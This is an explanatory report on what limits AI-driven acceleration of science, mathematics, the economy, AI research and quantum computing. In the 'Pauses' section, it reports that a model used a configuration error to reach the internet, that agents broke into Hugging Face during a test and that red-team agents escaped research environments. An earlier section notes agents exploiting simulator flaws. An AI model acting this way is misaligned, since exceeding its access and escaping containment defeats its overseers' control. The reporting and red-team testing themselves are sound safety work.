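Several papers from 2026 assume that AI makes ideas easy to produce and examine what would then slow science down. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the limit is physical validation. AI can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but confirming one can mean making the material and measuring it. Some of the raw materials are scarce, and in particle physics a test may need a machine that took years to build.

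In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) names four things that would stay scarce: good choices about what to test, access to the physical world, sound judgement of what the evidence supports, and institutions that can take responsibility for a decision. He imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut the list to 40. The programme picks six to make, but the instrument has time to measure only two, and that limit would be the same if the agents proposed a hundred times as many.

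Better AI should be better at choosing and judging, which removes part of the problem. DeBardeleben raises this objection himself and replies that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement that nobody has made. That reply works for access to equipment but much less well for choosing, which is mostly reasoning. Still, reasoning without new data may eventually stop leading to new ideas. DeBardeleben describes an AI system that built a network of scientific concepts over up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point, and the extra computing went into connecting ideas already in the network.

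Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, points out that researchers often leave failed experiments out of their papers, so a model trained on the literature learns much more about what works than about where it stops working. Many entries in large antibody databases are also incomplete, with a sequence but no record of what the antibody binds to or how strongly. Laboratories could fix the first problem by keeping and sharing better records of failed experiments, but completing the antibody entries requires new measurements.

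These are informed arguments, but none includes a measurement of *u*. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, so he has an interest in concluding that national laboratories will matter more. Tomašev and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, so they have a less obvious motive to stress what reasoning cannot do.

### Mathematics moves the queue to checking

Mathematicians need no specimens or telescope time, so *u* should be close to zero in their field. That already seems to be the case for the degree–diameter problem, the task of finding the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps of each other. A public table lists the best known answer for 126 versions of the problem, and a computer can check a new entry exactly. DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements in 2026 up to 7 October,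 affecting 80 versions. He warns that the older history is incomplete and that the count does not prove AI was the cause.

Proofs are harder to check than networks. In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, after posing about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

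At that rate, the 372 groups took about 1,100 hours of machine time. If each group took an expert just one week to check, all of them would take more than seven years of expert time. A few hundred experts could do it in a week, but many of the problems are so specialised that few people can judge the answers.

OpenAI reduced the checking work by translating many of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every logical step. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Human readers have to check the rest. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others. Three withdrawals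 out of 722 is a tiny proportion, but it is a poor estimate of the true error rate while so much remains unchecked.

Reviewers disagree about the results. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of them to prove correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without Lean versions. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era for mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings when they came out, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on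 a favourite problem and found it unintelligible.

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement captures the original problem, whether the result is new and whether it matters. Proof checkers also don't catch missing citations. After the August release, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, as Scientific American reported.

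OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, gives a rough idea of the times involved. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. If only the search got faster, the whole process could become at most about six times as fast. AI will probably speed up formalisation too, and the remaining limit would then be the time mathematicians need to understand and accept the result. A later proof can build on an earlier one before anyone has understood it, but it may then repeat the earlier proof's mistakes. The sign error spread to two further manuscripts in this way.

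### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists make a similar argument about entire economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a collection of tasks that complement each other, so the scarcest task, the weak link, limits total output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, while at σ = 1 or above, unlimited output of one task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3.

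Suppose that AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, and that these tasks used to account for a share *s* of the economy's costs. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1% at σ = 0.3 and by about 2% at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. The gain in this case depends heavily on σ. Output rises by about 18% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5, but it more than triples at σ = 0.75.

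The formula also treats the displaced workers as idle. If they instead moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output at σ = 0.3 would rise by about 48% before any new investment. This is much more than 18%, but still far from an explosion.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. In their model, automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation, but research depends on the same weak links as everything else. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even 10% a year is well short of a century of growth in a decade. A hundred years at 2% multiplies income about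 sevenfold, and doing that in ten years would take growth of about 22% a year. The fast case also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the 2% they take as the current rate.

The simulations deserve less trust than the formula. Jones and Tonetti mark their March 2026 draft as preliminary, and the results have changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. By July, growth in the fastest scenario reached 13% in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The history of automation behind these figures comes from asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a method Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

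The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti expect. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that people must still decide which hypothesis to test, and that the large gains will come only once machines do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. The main dispute is over when the last tasks will be automated. If AI and robots could do nearly everything by the mid-2030s, weak links would do little to slow growth by 2041. But if a tenth of essential tasks still needed people, those tasks could hold growth down for the whole period.

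### What could loosen the limits

AI could raise the ceiling of 1/*u* by reducing *u*. In the ten-month project, experiments take six months, so *u* is 60% and the ceiling is 1.7. But some of those experiments may have been unnecessary, and a better researcher would have skipped them.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calculates how much time researchers can save by choosing better hypotheses. In his model, a researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. When good hypotheses are rare, the gain from replacing one researcher with another is at most the ratio of their β values. A researcher who always picks the best hypothesis is therefore at most ten times faster than one with a β of 0.1. In the ten-month project, a tenfold gain would shrink the six months of experiments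 to about 18 days. That would lower *u* to 6% and raise the ceiling on the overall speed-up to nearly 17, so a tenfold speed-up would be possible.

That makes better-chosen experiments a serious answer to Amdahl's law, but only if nine out of ten experiments are avoidable today. If only half are, *u* falls to 30% and the ceiling is 3.3. The remaining experiments also take as long as before. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser still needed the time of about nine tests, or 9 units when each test took one unit and 902 when each took 100.

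Simulation also reduces *u* when it takes the place of a slow physical test. Researchers already use it to screen battery electrolytes and to study how drugs bind to proteins. Tomašev and colleagues recommend it as a filter but not as a replacement for experiments, because simulators are approximate and AI agents are good at finding designs that exploit a simulator's flaws. Ding describes a protein-design study in which AlphaFold 3 passed a substantial proportion of candidates that did not work.

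Old data can help in the same way. In one study of materials synthesis that Ding cites, a model trained on past laboratory records, including the failures, recommended conditions that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for human experts. That saves only about 12% of the attempts per success, because the experts were already right most of the time. Old records could save much more in fields where experts usually fail. These records are weaker evidence for cause and effect. Hospital records might show that patients on a certain drug live longer, but the drug may have gone to healthier patients, and finding out usually takes a trial.

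Robotic laboratories mostly raise throughput. Ding cites a project that measured the folding stability of proteins about 776,000 times under consistent conditions, which no team could do by hand. Robots can reduce *u* a little by working through the night and starting each step as soon as the last one ends, but they cannot make a crystal grow faster. DeBardeleben adds that robots suit work with standard samples and procedures much better than field studies or one-off observations.

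Running many experiments at once can sometimes make up for each one being slow. If a design involves ten yes-or-no choices, a laboratory can test all 1,024 combinations at once instead of settling the choices one by one. Testing every combination quickly gets expensive, because twenty choices produce more than a million. It also fails when researchers cannot list the options in advance, which is common in work at the edge of a field.

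More investment buys more instruments, which increases throughput and, if much of the delay is queueing, also reduces *u*. If four of the six months of experiments are spent waiting for a machine, enough machines would cut *u* from 60% to 20% and raise the ceiling from 1.7 to 5. Better equipment can help even more, as in genome sequencing, where costs have fallen by several orders of magnitude. But large facilities take years to build. If a government orders one in 2036, once AI has made the need obvious, and it opens at the end of 2040, it will have run for only a year by the end of 2041.

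## AI: measured progress and the automation of AI research

AI research should be one of the first fields to speed up, because most of its experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for cells to grow or facilities to open. AI companies also have a strong incentive to use their own models for this research. A recent investigation at the AI company Anthropic found that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, but the company has withheld much of the evidence.

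### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tracks their time horizons, meaning how long a task they can complete. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks in software engineering and research, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts the same tasks. It succeeds less often on the longer ones, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has this form:

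P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At *k* = 1, a model with a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks would have an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks.

METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year.

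| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. On the old set, the last two doubling times were 165 and 109 days. The new set lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line through the same models steeper.

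Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that AI systems have little more trouble with tasks that take people 30 minutes than with tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty climbs steadily. The trend since 2024 starts with models such as GPT-4o, whose horizon was about six minutes, so part of its speed may come from the easier doublings below 30 minutes. But the horizon still doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already reached an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5.

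The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changes the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. It remains untested whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could also distort the doubling time.

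During 2026 the best models became too capable for the test to measure reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By May METR considered any value above 16 hours unreliable.

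In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

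Longer tasks don't necessarily make the test realistic. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer scores every task in the original suite, that none involves working with other agents and that very few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the human sample is too small and too closely connected to METR. These are good reasons not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon could replace an employee for a day and a half. They matter less for the horizon's growth rate, unless models have improved much faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

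That may be what has happened. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on those tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. But the comparison covers only four months, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, where the evidence for a speed-up is strongest.

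### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 (released in August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167.

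Epoch AI's two estimates of the index's recent rise are 14 and 15 points a year, and the rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16. Before April 2024 the index rose a little over half as fast. So improvement in the best publicly known models sped up once, around 2024, and has been fairly steady since. The points have no natural unit, and the index, like its benchmarks, is biased towards questions that are easy to mark.

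The index's steady rise has required very fast growth in developers' inputs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that each year computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold, hardware spending grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result threefold. Together, these multiply effective compute about 11-fold a year. AI that did only software research would directly speed up progress in just the third factor, algorithms.

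### When a software feedback loop accelerates

A software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms, does not necessarily accelerate. Suppose AI already does all of this research. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. The loop accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

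Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Each doubling of cumulative input takes twice as much new research as the one before, but the AI workforce is 2^*r* times larger, so the doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long. Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each doubling is faster than the last, and slows if *r* is below 1.

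The table assumes that the first doubling of cumulative research takes a year and ignores duplicated work.

| Doubling of cumulative research | Months taken, *r* = 1.5 | Software efficiency, *r* = 1.5 | Months taken, *r* = 0.5 | Software efficiency, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 2.8 times the start | 12 | 1.4 times the start |
| Second | 8.5 | 8 times | 17 | 2 times |
| Third | 6 | 23 times | 24 | 2.8 times |
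| Fourth | 4.2 | 64 times | 34 | 4 times |

Software becomes 64 times as efficient in about 31 months in the accelerating case, compared with about 150 years in the fading case. Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency after 41 months, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect physical and practical limits to bend such growth into an S-shaped curve long before then, but they say nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

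In the idea production function used for technology as a whole, *r* equals λ/β. MacAskill and Moorhouse's values of λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 give an *r* of 0.31, so a software loop can accelerate only if algorithms are much easier to improve than technology in general. That is possible, since algorithms have improved quickly for a decade. The simple model leaves out the computing power that AI research needs for experiments. If twice as many AI researchers share the same chips, they will get less than twice as much done.

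A fading loop can still speed up AI a great deal while hardware grows. With *r* = 0.5 and hardware growing 2.5-fold a year, software efficiency would eventually also grow 2.5-fold a year, and the AI workforce would grow more than sixfold a year. But progress would depend on the supply of chips, and would slow when growth in that supply slowed.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and holding about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This compression factor of 2 applies to one company and one kind of task, and METR would not be surprised if the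 true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included all developers' models, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before, and METR says its own is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

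METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change in pace, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

If the index rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, then doubling its pace without faster growth in hardware would require algorithms to improve about 34-fold a year instead of threefold, based on Genewein and colleagues' figures. Anthropic's numbers may differ from these industry averages, but a jump that large is a reason to suspect that the index overstates the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR lists two ways this could happen: the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

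Staff estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, partly because of its sample size and framing. Even if the polls were right, Amdahl's law implies that a 12-fold personal gain would only double the company's pace if about 45% of the research timetable had not sped up at all.

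Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate *r*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

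Earlier, in August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time it makes two years of progress in one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August document put the central estimate just below two, thought it more likely too high than too low, and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. No available measure is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the August denial is weak evidence against the later finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible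 that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A doubled pace could also be a one-time increase from better tools, after which the pace stays level until the tools improve again. To show that a software loop was sustaining itself, METR would need to see the pace keep rising while hardware stayed fixed. Anthropic's hardware grew throughout the year, and its researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs that it soon might.

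### How much of the research AI does

In September Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its Claude models lead under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and whether Claude led a piece of work is a matter of judgement. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation in which the share approaches 100% by the end of 2027. That assumes the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was. If companies automate the easiest work first, as one would expect, progress will slow before the last tasks.

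OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured this itself, and people still chose the research priorities. The company aims to build an AI system that can do the work of a full researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic says that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025, but the company's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity, not quality. Tom's Hardware describes a more informative internal test, in which each new model tries to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and an unreleased model made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is direct evidence that AI can improve AI software, at least when the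 improvement is easy to measure. But the companies reported all of these figures themselves, and nobody has audited them. Anthropic published its code figures days after filing to go public.

Outside tests show weaker results when the work calls for judgement. In METR's November update, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In July, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and newer models have come out since, but both tests suggest that agents can run experiments without producing research that specialists value.

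This weakness matters for a feedback loop because AI companies already have enough ideas that a computer can test. They have to decide which training run to try next, and testing that choice may take weeks and millions of dollars. Developers train models by rewarding success, which works well in coding and mathematics but much less well where success takes a long time to appear or is hard to define. If judgement keeps improving more slowly than coding, people will remain the bottleneck for longer than the index suggests.

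In the pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), forecasters put the chance of six years of AI progress happening within two years at only 18%, even with very capable AI. That forecast looks low if progress is measured in points on the Epoch index. At the pace since April 2024, the index gains almost as much in two years as it would have gained in four at the earlier pace. If the whole field now moved twice as fast, two years would bring more than seven years' worth of progress at that earlier pace. But the forecasters may have had in mind a broader kind of progress than benchmark scores, and the early part of the index may be a poor guide to progress as far back as 2018.

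### Power, chips and money

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress before 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current pace, or accelerate if AI speeds up its own research. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a limit in computing, data or algorithms that would stop progress in the following 12 months. However, it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and is not confident in that conclusion. Those 12 months also end in late 2027, long before 2031, the near end of this report's five-to-fifteen-year range.

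Some of the recent speed may come from a one-time gain. *METR Time Horizons* argues that time horizons will grow more slowly once reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, takes up a large share of computing. Developers will then be unable to keep multiplying the budget for this training many times over. The post expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and the Epoch index showed no sign of it up to September 2026.

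Money is less of a constraint than it looked a few years ago. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. While revenue grows faster than spending on hardware, companies can pay for more of their chips and power out of sales. But spending cannot outgrow the economy for a decade. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $1,000 in ten years, so existing abilities would keep spreading even if the best models stopped improving.

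### Pauses and calls to slow down

AI companies deliberately slowed some of their work in 2026, mostly after security failures. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

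OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and internal use of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, now bars internet access while training its most advanced models.

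Such pauses are too short to change a forecast for the 2030s. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, eleven days of lost progress is about 0.4 points. A lasting slowdown would probably need several companies to agree. On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. Anthropic had said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. METR's figures run to October, and KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that Amodei made his appeal while METR was at Anthropic measuring how much its AI development was speeding up.

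## Quantum computing: error correction, roadmaps and what AI can shorten

Quantum computing is a good test of how far AI can speed up a field that depends on new hardware. An AI system can redesign a quantum algorithm without using a quantum computer, but engineers still have to build one that can run it. Code-breaking is a useful measure of the field's pace because the target has stayed the same for years and anyone can check the answer.

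### Why a reliable qubit takes many unreliable ones

A physical qubit can be a single circuit, ion or atom. Designers of large machines usually assume that it makes an error about once in a thousand operations. Breaking a common encryption key takes billions of operations, so engineers spread the information of each logical qubit over many physical ones. They use extra qubits to check whether neighbouring qubits still agree, because reading those qubits directly would destroy the information. An ordinary computer program, the decoder, then works out which errors probably occurred.

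In the surface code, the most widely used scheme, physical qubits sit on a square grid and interact only with their nearest neighbours. The code's distance, *d*, determines how many errors it can correct at once. A code of distance 7 can correct any three, and one of distance 25 any twelve. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of one logical qubit as 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits, of which *d*² hold the information and the rest check it for errors.

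A larger code can correct more errors, but it also contains more qubits that can fail. It is more reliable only if the physical error rate is below a threshold. Above the threshold, errors accumulate faster than the code can correct them, and the introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) describes encoding at those error rates as self-defeating. In simulations reported in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013), the threshold was between about 0.5% and 1.1% per operation.

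Below the threshold, the logical error rate follows a simple rule:

ε ≈ *A* · Λ^(−(*d* + 1)/2)

Here ε is the chance of a logical error in each cycle of checks, *A* is a constant, and Λ is roughly the threshold divided by the physical error rate. Each time *d* rises by two, ε falls by a factor of Λ. If Λ is below 1, adding physical qubits makes logical errors more likely.

Google's Willow chip passed this test in 2024. According to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Λ was 2.14, and a distance-7 logical qubit made of 101 physical qubits had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle.

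### How many physical qubits one logical qubit needs

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) describes a code-breaking machine with up to 1,600 logical qubits that checks for errors a million times a second during each 12-hour run. That gives about 70 trillion chances for a logical error per run. To finish most runs without one, the machine needs an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per cycle. Gidney projects that a code distance of 25 is enough if physical errors occur at a rate of 0.1%. The formula gives 1,249 physical qubits for each logical one at that distance, and Gidney uses 1,352 to leave some space between logical qubits.

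Improving physical qubits can help more than adding them. At Willow's Λ of 2.14, reaching a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would take a code distance of 81, or about 13,000 physical qubits for each logical one. Halving Willow's physical error rate would double Λ and reduce that number to about 3,700.

The rule may also stop working at very low error rates. In a test with a simpler code, Google's researchers found that bursts of errors struck many qubits simultaneously about once an hour, or once every three billion cycles. That is hundreds of thousands of times too often for Gidney's calculation, so engineers would have to find and remove the cause.

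### The machines of late 2026

Quantinuum's Helios, a quantum computer that uses electrically charged atoms, has the lowest published logical error rate. In October 2026 it stored a logical qubit with about five errors per million cycles. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives 772 per million for Google's best comparable result. Errors on Helios fell about 12-fold with each step in code distance, far more than on Google's Willow chip. The largest logical qubit on Helios used only 37 physical qubits.

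Storing quantum information is easier than calculating with it. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that a simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000, roughly ten times as often as storage did. Helios also has only 98 physical qubits, enough for two logical qubits of the largest size. Trapped-ion machines like Helios are typically slow too, taking about a millisecond per cycle, compared with a microsecond for superconducting circuits.

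Quantinuum projects that 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion. This is a fair extrapolation, because if each step keeps cutting errors 12-fold, the company would reach that rate in six or seven more steps, when its code would use about 270 to 330 physical qubits per logical qubit. But Quantinuum has measured the 12-fold gain over two steps, and the projection assumes that it will continue through all the others.

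Other teams have demonstrated more logical qubits at lower quality. Microsoft and Quantinuum demonstrated four in April 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft and Quantinuum shatter quantum computing boundaries with record-breaking error correction*. Microsoft and Atom Computing entangled 24 that November, as Live Science's *New quantum computing milestone smashes entanglement world record* reports. In July 2026, IBM (2026) announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits with 2,415 two-qubit operations. IBM says encoding reduced errors tenfold. By comparison, a logical qubit on Helios was nearly a hundred times better than its components.

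The number of logical qubits grew from four to 70 in a little over two years, but the later ones are not necessarily as well protected as the earlier ones. In September 2026 the company Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits from 80 physical ones, and a code with fewer than three physical qubits per logical qubit can catch few errors. For a long calculation, two logical qubits that fail once in a million cycles may be closer to what engineers need than 70 that fail once in a thousand.

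### Roadmaps and their record

IBM and Quantinuum promise fault-tolerant computers, which keep errors under control throughout a calculation, by 2029. In October 2026 IBM said its machine, Starling, was on course, and Quantinuum (2026) said its hardware's accuracy was already in the target range for its machine, Apollo. IBM is also aiming for 100,000 physical qubits by 2033, according to Jacobs in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*. Google's researchers were more guarded in their 2024 paper, writing that Willow's performance, if scaled, could meet the requirements of large algorithms.

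Companies have met their qubit-count targets more reliably than their hopes for error correction. In January 2023, U.Today's *How to Hack Blockchain* said that IBM expected its Condor chip to pass 1,000 qubits that year, and the finished chip had 1,121. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022), a review of the field, says that people expected Google's 72-qubit Bristlecone chip, announced in 2018, to put the surface code into practice. Google did not report a surface code below the threshold until 2024. Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a target, so the public record probably makes them look more reliable than they are.

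The best outside check is the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative of DARPA, the American military's research agency. It is meant to determine whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than they cost. Companies describe a concept in Stage A, set out a development plan in Stage B and let government experts test their hardware in Stage C. A company can receive up to $300 million in Stage C.

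As of 8 October 2026, DARPA listed six companies in Stage C, in which it tests hardware: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. Quantinuum was in Stage B and Google in Stage A, despite their results in error correction. Companies joined at different times, so the stages are not a ranking. DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033. This judgement deserves some weight because DARPA has studied the plans of more than 20 organisations, including unpublished details. But four of the six companies had only just entered Stage C.

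### The shrinking estimate for breaking RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a widely used encryption standard. Its public key is the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the primes efficiently. Nobody has a quantum computer large enough to do this, but researchers have repeatedly estimated how large it would have to be.

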